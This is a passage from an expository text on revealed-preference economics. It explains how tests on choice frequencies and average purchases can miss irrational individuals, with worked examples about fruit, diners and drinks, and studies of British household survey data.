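In the top row, *a* and *b* are both 7/12, so at least one person in six is a violator. The averages look consistent because the people who buy outer bundles buy so much of the cheap fruit that they pull both averages outside the other budget. In the bottom row, *a* and *b* are both one half, and everyone may be rational, since half the people could be apple lovers and half pear lovers. Yet the averages look inconsistent, because the average shopper could have afforded each of her bundles when she bought the other. The test on averages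 depends on how far each purchase lies from the crossing point, while the test on shares depends only on how many people are on each side of it.

Allen and colleagues also applied these tests to a 2006 experiment by Keith Chen and co-workers, in which three capuchin monkeys traded tokens for slices of apple and another food at two sets of prices. Each monkey chose between 6 and 22 times at each set, and the researchers observed every choice. Two of the three monkeys violated GARP, but all three passed both the test on averages and the test on shares. A single inner choice at each set of prices makes a monkey inconsistent, but its shares fail the test only if inner choices are common. The monkey that satisfied GARP made the fewest choices, so it had the fewest chances to violate it.

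### How much overlap is plausible

The bounds allow any overlap between the people who buy inner bundles on the two occasions. Some overlaps are more plausible than others, and Hoderlein and Stoye found that with two goods the bounds correspond to intuitive assumptions about behaviour.

Shoppers can be lined up on each occasion by how many apples they bought. Those with inner bundles are at the apple end of the line on the first occasion and at the pear end on the second. If everyone keeps her place, the two groups overlap only when *a* + *b* exceeds 1, and then only by the excess, which gives the lower bound. If the order reverses, so that whoever bought the most apples now buys the fewest, the smaller group falls entirely within the larger, which gives the upper bound. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states the general theorem, which Maurice Fréchet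 published in 1951, that perfectly matched and perfectly reversed orders are the two extremes for any two distributions.

Independence, where a person's first purchase has no bearing on her second, lies between them. The share of violators is then *a* × *b*, as it was for Becker's impulsive households.

If tastes last, shoppers who bought a lot of apples on the first occasion will tend to do so again. They will then be less likely than others to buy an inner bundle on the second occasion, so the share of violators will be below *a* × *b*. This lowers the maximum from 50% to 25% for shares of 50% and 50%, and from 10% to 1% for Im and Rehbeck's shares of 10% and 10%. Their population reaches 10% only because exactly the same people buy the dearer fruit both times. That seems unlikely for apples and pears, though less so for goods that people value for being expensive.

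An economist can therefore defend reading a pass as evidence of rationality by arguing that people's tastes persist from one budget to the other. But the shares cannot confirm this assumption, and it does not extend easily beyond two goods. With three or more, there is no single order in which to rank shoppers, and Hoderlein and Stoye found that plausible assumptions can then have counterintuitive implications. In their 2009 working paper, they describe the whole problem as one about copulas, which are functions that specify how separate distributions combine into a joint one.

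### Why larger samples do not help

So far, the economist has known *a* and *b* exactly. In practice she estimates them from a sample, which raises the question of whether a larger sample would expose the violators. Im and Rehbeck calculated how often samples from two populations would pass. In the first, each of the four kinds of shopper makes up a quarter. The second has the same proportions as Becker's random households: four ninths bargain hunters, two ninths apple lovers, two ninths pear lovers and one ninth violators. Im and Rehbeck assumed that a researcher draws the same number of people at random on each occasion, independently, and that a sample passes if its two shares add up to no more than 100%.

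| People interviewed on each occasion | Passes with one quarter violators | Passes with one ninth violators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 96% |
| 50 | 54% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 53% | Virtually 100% |
| 500 | 51% | Virtually 100% |
| 1,000 | 51% | Virtually 100% |

In the population with one ninth violators, *a* and *b* are both a third, so their true sum is about 67%. In a small sample, the sum sometimes exceeds 100% by chance. As the sample grows, the shares approach their true values and this stops happening, so the test's power (its probability of rejecting the false hypothesis that everyone is rational) falls from about 4% towards zero.

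When a quarter of individuals are violators, the true sum is exactly 100%. A sample's sum is as likely to be above 100% as below it, and ties count as passes. Ties become rarer in larger samples, so the pass rate falls towards a limit of 50%.

The failures in this case are not really evidence of irrationality. A population of half apple lovers and half pear lovers has the same values of *a* and *b*, so its samples would fail just as often even though every member is rational. Economists normally reject rationality only when the sum exceeds 100% by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, the researcher would reject it for either population about one time in twenty, however many people she interviewed.

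A larger sample measures the two shares more precisely, but not the overlap between the two groups. More data will eventually reveal a true sum above 100%, but will only make a pass more certain if the sum is lower.

Im and Rehbeck also proved that a sample can pass even when nobody in the population is rational. Suppose half the people buy the crossing bundle first and an inner bundle second, while the other half do the reverse. If the researcher happens to interview only members of the first half on the first occasion and only members of the other half on the second, she will see only crossing bundles, and the sample will pass. They also proved that a sample from a wholly rational population can fail completely. This happens if she meets only apple lovers on the first occasion and only pear lovers on the second, because every purchase she sees is then an inner bundle.

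These results show only that such samples exist. With ten people drawn at random on each occasion, the chance of interviewing only the required half both times is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Such samples would be a more serious concern if the survey systematically missed certain people, and Im and Rehbeck point out that some people are hard to reach. Interviewing the same people on both occasions rules out both errors, even if the researcher looks only at the shares. A mixed population could still pass, but the researcher could then check each person's two purchases.

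A survey of different people can still narrow the bounds if it records something fixed about them, such as year of birth. Suppose that half the population buys an inner bundle on each occasion, so that the population as a whole passes the test and could contain anywhere from 0% to 50% violators. Suppose also that the share on each occasion is 80% among the older half and 20% among the younger half. The older half fails the test on its own, because its two shares add up to 160%. At least 60% of its members must therefore be violators, which is at least 30% of the whole population. In the combined shares, younger bargain hunters offset these older violators, and dividing the population by age rules out swaps between the two groups.

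*Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) treats a more general case, in which a researcher knows the shares for the whole population but has incomplete records for individuals. These records can narrow the bounds substantially even when no record covers both occasions. How much they help depends on how much the recorded groups differ. If old and young had bought inner bundles at the same rate, dividing the population by age would have left the range at 0% to 50%.

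## Tests on British household spending surveys

Britain's Family Expenditure Survey recorded the spending of around 7,000 households a year. It drew a new random sample each year, so the data are a repeated cross-section, showing what different people bought at different dates. Economists have tested the data for rationality many times, first using average purchases and later choice frequencies. Most of these tests found no significant evidence against rationality. How much this tells us about the households depends on which kinds of irrationality each test could have detected.

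### Why national totals rarely fail

Before they turned to household surveys, economists usually applied GARP to national totals, which seldom violate it, mainly because of economic growth. Suppose the average person spends 100 on two goods that each cost 1. A year later, the first good costs 1.05, the second still costs 1, and she spends 106. The most expensive bundle she could have bought in the first year, 100 units of the first good, now costs 105, so she can still afford everything she could afford before. She could not have afforded any bundle that now costs 106 in the first year, so her choices in the two years cannot violate GARP.

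In real economies, relative prices change little from year to year while incomes rise, so budget lines rarely cross. Varian met this problem in his applied work in 1982. In 1987, Stephen Bronars measured how it affects the power of GARP tests by calculating how often Becker's random spenders would fail them. National totals, like all averages, can also violate GARP even when every household is consistent.

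### Choosing the budgets

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003), in *Nonparametric Engel curves and revealed preference*, found a way to remove the effect of growth. They assumed that all households interviewed in the same year faced the same prices. Some households spent much more than others, so a single year's survey shows how purchases change with the size of the budget when prices stay fixed. For each good and each year, they averaged over households with similar budgets to estimate an Engel curve, which gives the share of spending that goes to the good at each level of total spending. From these curves they could estimate average purchases in any year at any budget.

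They then chose the budgets that made a violation as likely as possible. They began with the average bundle bought at some level of spending in 1974. They set the 1975 budget at exactly the cost of that bundle in 1975 prices, and found what households with that budget bought. They used the 1975 bundle to set the 1976 budget in the same way, and so on to the last year.

To see why this works, suppose the first bundle is three apples and six pears, bought for 12 when apples cost 2 and pears 1. In the second year the prices swap, and the same bundle costs 15. A household with exactly 15 to spend contradicts the first choice if it buys more than six pears, and such bundles make up a fifth of its budget line. With 20 to spend, the proportion falls to a fifteenth, and with 24 or more it is zero. A household with less than 15 could not afford the first bundle, so its purchase would not reveal a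 preference for anything over that bundle.

Blundell and colleagues proved a general version of this, assuming that households with larger budgets never buy less of any good. If any series of budgets leads to a violation, the chosen series does too, as long as both start from the same 1974 bundle and compare the years in the same order. Data that pass the test could still contain violations when the years are compared in a different order.

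The researchers used 75,753 two-adult households with cars, interviewed between 1974 and 1993, and divided their spending among 22 goods, from bread and beer to petrol. They followed seven paths that started from different points in the 1974 distribution of spending. For comparison, they also tested the purchases of households with the mean and median budgets of each year, without removing growth.

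| Starting point in 1974 | Violations in the raw estimates | Significant at 10% | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25th percentile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Each year's median budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each year's mean budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |

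The mean and median budgets produced no violations even in the raw estimates, as expected when budgets grow. The seven chosen paths produced 45 violations, 39 of them from the two highest starting points. None was significant at the 5% level, even though the researchers tested each comparison separately, which usually produces some false alarms.

On the path that starts at the median, the raw estimates are consistent from 1974 to 1985, but the 1986 purchases contradict those for 1985. Blundell and colleagues used the consistent years to calculate how much the cost of living had risen. For a household at the 1974 median, they estimated that the cost of living in 1993 was between 5.38 and 5.49 times its 1974 level. Using only each year's median purchases gave a range of 3.99 to 5.65. They also found that the cost of living rose more for poorer households than for richer ones between 1974 and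 1985. These figures measure welfare only if the average purchases reflect what households want.

### What the method could have caught

Blundell and colleagues also measured the power of their method by applying it to three kinds of simulated consumer facing the actual prices of 1974 to 1993.

Consumers of the first kind chose at random from everything their budgets would buy, like Becker's impulsive households. All 10,000 violated GARP, which was possible because the data covered a long series of years and prices. With only two goods, two years and a small change in prices, about half of such consumers would have satisfied GARP.

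The second kind of simulated consumer always divided their budgets in the same proportions, which is rational, but their purchases were recorded with errors. When the variance of these errors was 0.5% of the variance in budget shares among real households, 61% of the simulated consumers violated GARP. The figure rose to 87% at 1% and 97% at 2%.

Consumers of the third kind adjusted slowly, each year moving a fixed fraction of the way from last year's purchases to the best bundle for the current prices and budget. Starting from the median, they violated GARP only if that fraction was below 0.26. A consumer who moved 30% of the way each year would have passed, although she would take about three years to make two-thirds of her adjustment to a new price.

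The test rejected every random spender in the simulation, but it could miss random spending in the survey. The researchers followed each simulated spender individually, while the survey gave them only averages over many households, and the average of enough random spenders passes the test. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that one would want to call such purchases the outcome of a "rational" procedure.

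The results for measurement error indicate roughly how many households an average needs before this happens. Averaging over *n* independent households divides the variance by *n*. If households' budget shares varied at random, as widely as real ones do, an average of 200 households would have 0.5% of the variance of a single household and would still produce a raw violation about 61% of the time. With several thousand households, violations would become rare. Small samples may explain why so many of the raw violations in the survey came from the 99th percentile, where the estimates use few households and are least precise.

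Averaging does not, by contrast, remove slow adjustment. If all households adjust at the same rate, their average does too, and the method would not detect the slow adjustment unless it were very slow.

Blundell and colleagues averaged purchases across households to remove differences in taste, errors in the records, and mistakes that cancel out. But those mistakes are also what would show that individual households are inconsistent. They found that the average purchases at each level of spending could have come from one rational consumer, apart from sampling error. This leaves open whether any actual household's purchases could have. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) later used revealed-preference conditions to predict how demand responds to prices, and measured departures from these conditions as changes in preferences. Because the households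 differ each year, researchers cannot tell a change in tastes from inconsistency.

### Bounds on the number of violators

Hoderlein and Stoye used the same survey but kept the whole distribution of purchases. They compared pairs of years and estimated lower and upper limits on the share of people who would violate WARP. The upper limits were often above zero, but the lower limits were not significantly above zero. In the working-paper version, they concluded that the data were consistent with WARP.

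For many pairs of years, then, the survey is compatible both with no violators and with some. An upper limit of zero is more informative because it means that nobody violated WARP between those two years. But it arises only when nobody bought an inner bundle in one of the years. This can happen because the two budgets did not cross, in which case no household could have violated WARP.

Comparing years in pairs also misses longer cycles. Each pair of years may fit a population of rational people even though no single such population fits all the years together.

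### Fitting a rational population to all the years

Kitamura and Stoye solved this problem with a test that uses many budgets at once. They first divide each budget into pieces, called patches, according to which other budgets the bundles there are also affordable on. With two budgets, the patches are the inner and outer segments. With three budgets that all cross, and at least three goods, each budget has four patches: bundles affordable on both of the other budgets, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither. A bundle's exact position within its patch doesn't affect whether a person's choices are consistent.

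A person's type is the list of patches she chooses, one from each budget. In the case of three budgets there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 types, and 25 of them are rational. The population passes if some mixture of the rational types reproduces the share of people on every patch. In symbols, let π be the list of observed shares, and let A be a table with one column for each rational type, containing a 1 for each patch that the type chooses and a 0 for each patch that it does not. The test asks whether there are non-negative weights ν such that

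Aν = π.

The number of types grows quickly. With seven years and five goods, Kitamura and Stoye had to list as many as 336,467 rational types. Their program builds each type one year at a time and discards it as soon as its choices form a cycle.

Even if a population is rational, shares estimated from a sample often do not fit rational choice exactly. Kitamura and Stoye therefore measure the distance from the estimated shares to the nearest shares that a rational population could produce. They then simulate samples from a rational population close to the data. The p-value is the proportion of these samples whose distance is at least as large, and a low p-value is evidence against rationality.

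They applied the test to 26,341 households with a car and at least one child, interviewed between 1975 and 1999. Yearly samples ranged from 715 to 1,509 households. For each year they used the median budget. Since few households spend exactly the median, they also used households that spent more or less to estimate the shares, and used income to correct for the possibility that big spenders have different tastes. They began with three broad goods (food, services and other non-durable goods), then split the last category to get versions with four and five goods.

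The 75 tests each covered seven or eight consecutive years. In 67 of them, the estimated shares did not exactly fit any rational population. But the lowest p-value was 0.13, so none of these failures was statistically significant.

Kitamura and Stoye explain why small failures were so common. In the block from 1984 to 1991, for example, the shares of households buying inner bundles in 1988 and 1991 added up to 100.6%, just over the limit of 100%. When two budgets are almost the same and demand changes smoothly between them, the true shares add up to just under 100%, so estimates made separately for each year often exceed the limit slightly. With seven or eight budgets that cross, this has many chances to happen.

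The same explanation implies that these comparisons reveal very little about individuals. As with the apples and pears, when each share is close to a half, nearly half the population could violate WARP without affecting the result. If the two budgets are almost the same, these would still be violations, but most would waste little money, since neither purchase would have cost much less at the other year's prices.

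In some blocks, households had almost no opportunity to fail the test. With three goods, the median budgets for 1993 to 1999 had only nine patches in total, because only one pair of budgets crossed. There were four possible types, as in the example of apples and pears, and three of them were rational.

The test can detect choice frequencies that no rational population could produce. Kitamura and Stoye simulated choices that were consistent with rationality for every pair of three budgets but not for all three together. At the 5% level, their test rejected rationality in 33% of simulations with 100 households per budget and in 98% of those with 1,000. They also note that it rejected the hypothesis on real data in Hubner's 2018 study of singles and couples. But, as with two budgets, no sample is large enough to reveal inconsistent households if their combined purchases match what a rational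 population could produce, so it remains unknown how many of the British households were rational.

### Preferences over prices

A weakness of this test is that its result depends on how well purchases at the median budget are estimated. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018; final version 2023) avoids this estimation by testing a different hypothesis. In its model, consumers have no fixed budget for the goods in the survey. They weigh what they buy against the money it costs, which they could spend on other things.

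Such a consumer reveals preferences over prices. Suppose she buys five units of petrol and four of food when petrol costs 3 and food 1, spending 19. If both had cost 2, she would have been better off, because she could have bought the same things for 18 and had money left. Her choices are consistent if these comparisons never form a cycle.

This condition differs from GARP, and a consumer can satisfy one while violating the other. Deb and colleagues give an example with two goods. At prices of 2 and 1, a shopper buys only four units of the first good. At prices of 1 and 2, she buys only one unit of the second good. Her first purchase would have cost 4 instead of 8 at the second prices, so she reveals that she prefers the second prices. Her second purchase would have cost 1 instead of 2 at the first prices, so she also reveals that she prefers the first prices. She still satisfies GARP, because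 she spent only 2 on the second occasion, when her first bundle would have cost 4.

To test a population, economists can first divide each household's quantities by its total spending, so that every household spends 1. In the example, the two purchases become half a unit of the first good and half a unit of the second, each bought for 1. Each would have cost only 0.5 at the other purchase's prices, so the converted purchases violate WARP. More generally, the original purchases fit the new model if and only if the converted ones fit a random utility model. Economists can therefore apply Kitamura and Stoye's test directly to the spending shares in the survey, without first estimating what households would have bought at the median budget.

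Deb and colleagues applied the test to household surveys from Britain and Canada and reported that the data support the model. They also estimated the share of households that each price change made better or worse off. Their upper and lower limits on these shares were almost always less than ten percentage points apart.

Passing this test is consistent with even more kinds of unusual behaviour than passing the previous one, because the model covers people who pay little attention to prices, who keep separate mental budgets for different purposes, or who mind a price more when they had expected a lower one. A pass also does not show that every household fits the model. If some do not, the narrow limits on who gains and who loses may not hold.

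### Allowing preferences that run in a circle

Youmbi weakened the hypothesis in another way. In what he calls the random preference model, each person must satisfy WARP but may have longer preference cycles. With three budgets that all cross, this adds two types to the 25 rational ones, one for each direction a cycle can run.

A simple example shows the difference the two types make. Suppose that on each of three budgets, half the people buy a bundle that they could also afford, with money left over, on only one of the other two budgets. The other half buy a bundle that they could afford, again with money left over, on only the remaining one. Each person then likes each of her three bundles less than another that she chose. Among three bundles, these preferences must form a cycle, so everyone is irrational. A random utility test rejects these choice frequencies, but pairwise comparisons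 do not, because the relevant shares for any two budgets add up to exactly 100%. The random preference model also fits the frequencies, with half the population going round the cycle in each direction.

Youmbi tested both models on the British survey for 1975 to 1999. His sample of 46,391 households included single people as well as couples. With three goods, he rejected the random utility model at the 5% level in three of 19 seven-year blocks. Kitamura and Stoye had found nothing unusual in the same years.

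| Years | Kitamura and Stoye: p-value for random utility | Youmbi: p-value for random utility | Youmbi: p-value with cycles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–92 | 0.71 | 0.011 | 0.30 |
| 1987–93 | 0.74 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| 1988–94 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.35 |

With five goods and six-year blocks, Youmbi also rejected random utility in two of 20 blocks, 1987–92 and 1988–93, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.002. The model that allows cycles had a p-value of at least 0.05 in all 39 blocks, although one block was borderline. He concludes that households sometimes have intransitive preferences.

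The evidence for this is weaker than the individual p-values suggest, because a researcher who runs many tests will get some low p-values by chance. Youmbi corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of blocks in its set, which raises the lowest value with three goods to about 0.10 and the lowest with five goods to 0.04. Correcting for all 39 blocks together would raise the five-good value to 0.08. This correction is severe when blocks share most of their years, as these do. But the overlap also means that the five rejections are not independent. All five blocks contain the years 1988 to 1992, so one unusual feature of those years could account for every rejection.

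That feature could be a change in tastes rather than irrationality. All these tests assume that the distribution of tastes stays the same throughout each block. Kitamura and Stoye acknowledge that the make-up of the population changed slowly during the survey, and a change in tastes can produce frequencies that no fixed population of rational people would. The results also depend heavily on the choice of households. Adding single people and enlarging the sample lowered the p-value for 1988–94 from 0.70 to 0.005. The larger sample cannot fully explain the drop, because Youmbi's estimated shares were also further from those of any rational population.

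If the assumptions hold, a rejection shows that some households are inconsistent, but it does not identify them or put an upper limit on their number. The success of the weaker model also does not show that every household satisfies WARP.

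## The diners: a population with no rational member that passes

Shoppers who face two crossing budgets can pass the population test only if some of them are rational, because only bargain hunters, who are rational, can offset the violators. This guarantee does not hold with a fuller range of menus. Caliari and Petri describe a restaurant where the choice frequencies pass the test even though every diner may be irrational.

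### Chicken, steak and frogs' legs

Suppose a restaurant serves chicken, steak and frogs' legs, but sometimes runs out of one of them. Every diner ranks frogs' legs last, but half prefer chicken to steak and half prefer steak to chicken. All of them are rational, and together they produce these choice frequencies.

| Menu | Chicken | Steak | Frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | 50% | 50% | 0% |
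| Chicken, steak | 50% | 50% | – |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | 100% | – | 0% |
| Steak, frogs' legs | – | 100% | 0% |

Now suppose a different crowd comes to dinner. Half of them choose chicken when the menu is chicken and steak, but switch to steak when frogs' legs are available too. The other half do the opposite. None of them orders frogs' legs if anything else is on the menu. The next table compares the two crowds.

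| Diner | All three | Chicken or steak | Chicken or frogs' legs | Steak or frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks chicken, steak, frogs' legs | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Steak |
| Ranks steak, chicken, frogs' legs | Steak | Steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Switches to steak | Steak | Chicken | Chicken | Steak |
| Switches to chicken | Chicken | Steak | Chicken | Steak |

Both switchers violate property alpha, since each chooses a dish from the full menu but rejects it when only chicken and steak are on offer. But on every menu, the two switchers order the same two dishes between them as the two rational diners do. So a restaurant full of switchers, half of each kind, has exactly the frequencies in the first table. It passes the population test, and more data on frequencies would not reveal the violations.

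Switching can be sensible. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told a similar story about a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak. He switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. He would not eat either, but he takes them as a sign of a good chef. No fixed ranking of the dishes fits his choices, so he is irrational in the sense used here.

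The example works only if equal numbers of diners switch each way. If 60% switched to steak and 40% to chicken, adding frogs' legs to the menu would raise steak's share from 40% to 60%. That would violate regularity, so the population would fail the test. Caliari and Petri conclude more generally that irrational people whose mistakes all go the same way cannot look rational in the aggregate.

### A majority of 51%

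The rational population also has to be evenly split between chicken and steak. Suppose instead that 51% rank chicken first and steak second, and 49% rank them the other way round. Then 51% choose chicken from the full menu, and 51% choose it when the menu has only chicken and steak. In any population with these same shares, at least 51 + 51 − 100 = 2% of diners must choose chicken from both menus. Everyone chooses chicken over frogs' legs and steak over frogs' legs, so these diners follow the ranking chicken, steak, frogs' legs on every menu, and at least 2% of the population is rational.

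The remaining 98% may still be irrational, with 49% switching each way. So the frequencies at 51% allow almost as much irrationality as those at 50%, but they rule out a population in which everyone is irrational.

The result is less delicate when the two rankings differ more. Suppose that a share *x* of diners rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs third, and the rest have the reverse ranking. A share *x* then chooses chicken from the full menu. For all of these people to be irrational, each must reject chicken in at least one of its two pairs, because someone who chooses chicken from all three menus that include it is rational whichever she chooses between steak and frogs' legs. Only 1 − *x* of diners reject chicken for steak, and only 1 − *x* reject it for frogs' legs. So *x* can be at most 2(1 − *x*), and therefore at most two-thirds. The same argument applied to frogs' legs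 shows that *x* must be at least one-third. Caliari and Petri show that every split between these limits has an irrational representation, meaning that a population of only irrational people can reproduce the frequencies.

### Fréchet bounds for several menus

To generalise these arguments, we need a Fréchet bound for more than two events. Hoderlein and Stoye could work with two purchases at a time, but a ranking governs choices from every menu. For any events E₁, …, Eₘ,

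P(all of them occur) ≥ P(E₁) + … + P(Eₘ) − (m − 1).

We can see why by counting the people outside at least one event. A share 1 − P(Eⱼ) of the population is outside event Eⱼ, so the share outside at least one is at most the sum of these m shares, which is m − P(E₁) − … − P(Eₘ). Everyone else is in all the events.

Let Eⱼ be the event that a person chooses a particular dish from menu j. The bound then gives a minimum share for any complete pattern of choices. For the pattern of the 51% majority, this minimum is 51 + 51 + 100 + 100 − 300 = 2%, as before.

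An irrational representation may not exist even when this minimum is zero or less for every rational pattern, as an example from Caliari and Petri shows. Translated to the restaurant, 40% of diners rank chicken over steak over frogs' legs, and another 40% rank chicken over frogs' legs over steak. Another 10% rank steak over frogs' legs over chicken, and the last 10% rank frogs' legs over steak over chicken. On every menu that includes chicken, 80% of diners choose it. When chicken is off, half choose steak and half choose frogs' legs.

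For each of the two common rankings, the sum is 80 + 80 + 80 + 50 − 300 = −10%, so it may be that no diner has that ranking. But some diners must have one or the other. At least 80 + 80 + 80 − 200 = 40% of diners choose chicken from all three menus that include it. Each of these diners has the first ranking if she prefers steak to frogs' legs and the second if she prefers frogs' legs, so she is rational in either case.

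Every ranking has such a twin, which differs only in the order of the two worst options. A person who follows the ranking on every menu except that pair never chooses either option when something better is available, so her choice between the two cannot contradict her other choices. We therefore have to leave that pair out of the sum to find out how many people must be rational.

### The correlation bounds

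Caliari and Petri call the resulting inequalities the correlation bounds. Let K be the number of menus with at least two options. With N options in total, K = 2ᴺ − N − 1, which is 4 for three options and 11 for four. For a ranking P and a menu A, let c_P(A) be the option in A that P places highest, and let ρ(c_P(A), A) be the share of the population that chooses it from A. The frequencies satisfy the correlation bounds if, for every ranking P,

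Σ ρ(c_P(A), A) ≤ K − 2,

where the sum runs over all the menus except the pair made up of P's two worst options.

The sum has K − 1 terms, each at most 1, so the bound is only one below the largest value the sum could take. Equivalently, the shares of people who do *not* choose P's favourite on each of these K − 1 menus must add up to at least 100%. This means that people must depart from P at least once on average across these menus.

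With three options, the condition gives one bound for each option, because each ranking's sum contains the three shares of its top option, one for each menu on which that option appears. Those three shares must add up to no more than 200%. In the original restaurant, chicken and steak are both exactly at the limit, with 50 + 50 + 100 = 200%, and frogs' legs have 0%. With a 51% majority, chicken reaches 202%, and the excess of 2% is the minimum share of rational people found above.

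The main theorem is that choice frequencies for all K menus have an irrational representation if and only if they satisfy the correlation bounds. Caliari and Petri first proved this for frequencies that pass the population test, and the latest version of their paper extends it to frequencies that fail it.

The frequencies for tea, coffee and juice that passed the population test at the start are a less finely balanced case than the diners. Tea's three shares were 50%, 60% and 70%, which add up to 180%. Coffee's add up to 130% and juice's to 90%. All three totals are below 200%, so by the theorem a population with no rational member can produce the same table. Here is one such population.

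| Share of population | All three | Tea or coffee | Tea or juice | Coffee or juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Tea | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
| 10% | Tea | Tea | Juice | Coffee |
| 30% | Coffee | Tea | Tea | Coffee |
| 20% | Juice | Tea | Juice | Coffee |

Each of the four groups chooses a drink from the full menu but rejects it in one of the pairs. Every bound and every condition of the population test holds with a margin, so small changes to the frequencies would not change the result. Unlike the half-and-half restaurant, this example could hold in real data, where shares are never exactly equal.

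### Why the bounds are necessary

The Fréchet bound proves one direction of the theorem. Take any ranking P and apply the bound to the K − 1 menus in its sum. The share of people who choose P's favourite on every one of them is at least

Σ ρ(c_P(A), A) − (K − 2).

All these people are rational, and each one's ranking is either P or its twin. If the frequencies violate the correlation bound for P, this number is positive, and any population that produces them contains at least that many rational people. So frequencies with an irrational representation must satisfy the bound for every P.

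This direction does not depend on whether anyone in the original population holds P. If a large enough share of diners agree with P on one menu, and a large enough share of others agree with it on the next, some people must agree with it on every menu.

### Why they are sufficient

The other direction requires a way to build irrational people out of the frequencies. Caliari and Petri use people who follow a ranking on every menu but one. That menu can be any except the pair of worst options, and departing from the ranking on it always makes the person irrational.

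Suppose a person follows P except on menu B, where P's favourite is x and she chooses y. If B contains other options, she still chooses x when offered only x and y. She therefore chooses y from B but rejects it from the smaller menu, which violates property alpha. If B contains only x and y, P must rank some third option z below x, because x and y are not P's two worst options. She chooses x from x, y and z but rejects it when z is removed, which also violates property alpha.

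In the earlier population, two-thirds of diners rank chicken, steak, frogs' legs and one-third rank frogs' legs, steak, chicken. Chicken gets two-thirds of the choices on each of its three menus, for a total of 200%, which is exactly the limit. The two rankings lead to different choices on all three menus. We can therefore replace the whole population with three equal groups, each of which follows the majority ranking but copies the minority on a different one of the three menus.

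| Group | All three | Chicken or steak | Chicken or frogs' legs | Steak or frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | **Frogs' legs** | Chicken | Chicken | **Frogs' legs** |
| One-third | Chicken | **Steak** | Chicken | Steak |
| One-third | Chicken | Chicken | **Frogs' legs** | Steak |

The bold entries are the choices that the groups copy from the minority. On every menu, one-third of diners make the minority's choice and two-thirds make the majority's, as in the original population. One group also has to copy the minority's choice between steak and frogs' legs, since otherwise nobody would choose frogs' legs from that menu. Any of the three groups can do this, because that choice does not affect whether a diner is rational. All three groups violate property alpha.

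The same method works for any two rankings. Suppose they lead to different choices on d of the menus in P's sum. Then a group with d − 1 followers of P for every follower of the other ranking meets the bound for P exactly, and d irrational types in equal numbers can replace it. In the original restaurant, d = 2 because the rankings lead to different choices only on the full menu and on the menu of chicken and steak. The group therefore has one follower of each ranking, and the two switchers are the irrational types that can replace it.

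Most populations contain more than two rankings, and the proof divides them into groups of this kind. Suppose that 60% of diners rank chicken over steak over frogs' legs, 20% rank steak over chicken over frogs' legs, and 20% rank frogs' legs over steak over chicken. Chicken's shares are 60%, 60% and 80%, so the bound again holds exactly. The diners who rank steak first differ from the majority on two of the menus that include chicken, so we match them with an equal number from the majority and replace both groups with two irrational types. Those who rank frogs' legs first differ on three, so we match them with twice their number from the majority and replace both groups with three irrational types. The two steps use 20% and 40% of the population from the majority, so nobody is left over.

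This happens because someone who differs from P on d menus belongs to a group of d people, including herself, and departures from P average one per person when the bound holds exactly. The groups therefore make up exactly the whole population.

If none of the bounds holds exactly, we can replace groups in the population with irrational types, one group at a time, until either no rational people remain or one of the bounds holds exactly for those who do. We then finish as before. Caliari and Petri put this step geometrically. The frequencies that satisfy the bounds form a convex set, so any point in it is a mixture of its corners. They show that each corner has an irrational representation, so every point does too, because a mixture of irrational populations is itself irrational.

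When a bound holds exactly, the irrational population is almost unique. Every irrational person must depart from P at least once, and the average number of departures is exactly one, so everyone departs exactly once. Caliari and Petri prove that the frequencies then determine how many people make each departure, except for choices between P's two worst options. In the half-and-half restaurant, the two switchers are the only possible irrational population.

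The irrational people in these constructions are nearly rational. With four options, there are 11 menus, and each person follows a ranking on at least nine of them. At most 384 of the 20,736 possible choice functions (less than 2%) are of this kind, and Caliari and Petri note that the proportion tends to zero as the number of options grows. So doubting that people choose wildly from menu to menu is no reason to dismiss the theorem. But the theorem also doesn't support the idea that a passing population could consist of people with no settled tastes at all, because when a bound holds exactly, every irrational member comes close to having a ranking.

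### Which populations have an irrational representation

Two rules of thumb follow from the theorem. If no ranking accounts for more than a quarter of a rational population, the population's frequencies always have an irrational representation. If one ranking accounts for more than (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the population, the frequencies never have one.

To prove the first, take any ranking P. People with ranking P or its twin make up at most half the population, and they choose P's favourite on all K − 1 menus in the sum. Everyone else differs from P on at least two of those menus, because differing on only one would make them irrational, so they agree with P on at most K − 3. The sum for P is therefore at most the average of K − 1 and K − 3, which is K − 2.

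The proof only requires that each ranking and its twin together make up no more than half the population. This covers the drinks example, in which 30% of people rank tea, coffee, juice and another 20% rank tea, juice, coffee. Even this weaker condition is not necessary, because two-thirds of diners in the earlier example shared one ranking and the frequencies still had an irrational representation.

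The second rule follows from the bound. If a share μ of the population holds ranking P, then P's favourite on each menu gets at least a share μ of the choices, so the sum for P is at least μ(K − 1). This exceeds K − 2 when μ is greater than (K − 2)/(K − 1).

| Number of options | Menus with at least two options (K) | Largest share one ranking can have |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 11 | 90% |
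| 5 | 26 | 96% |
| 6 | 57 | 98.2% |

A population can reach these limits if everyone outside the majority has the reverse of the majority's ranking. With four dishes, suppose 90% of diners share one ranking and 10% hold its reverse. The two rankings lead to different choices on all ten menus in the sum, so ten irrational types, each making up 10% of the population, can replace everyone without changing the choice frequencies. An economist who saw these frequencies would probably conclude that tastes were nearly unanimous, even though it is possible that no diner has a ranking.

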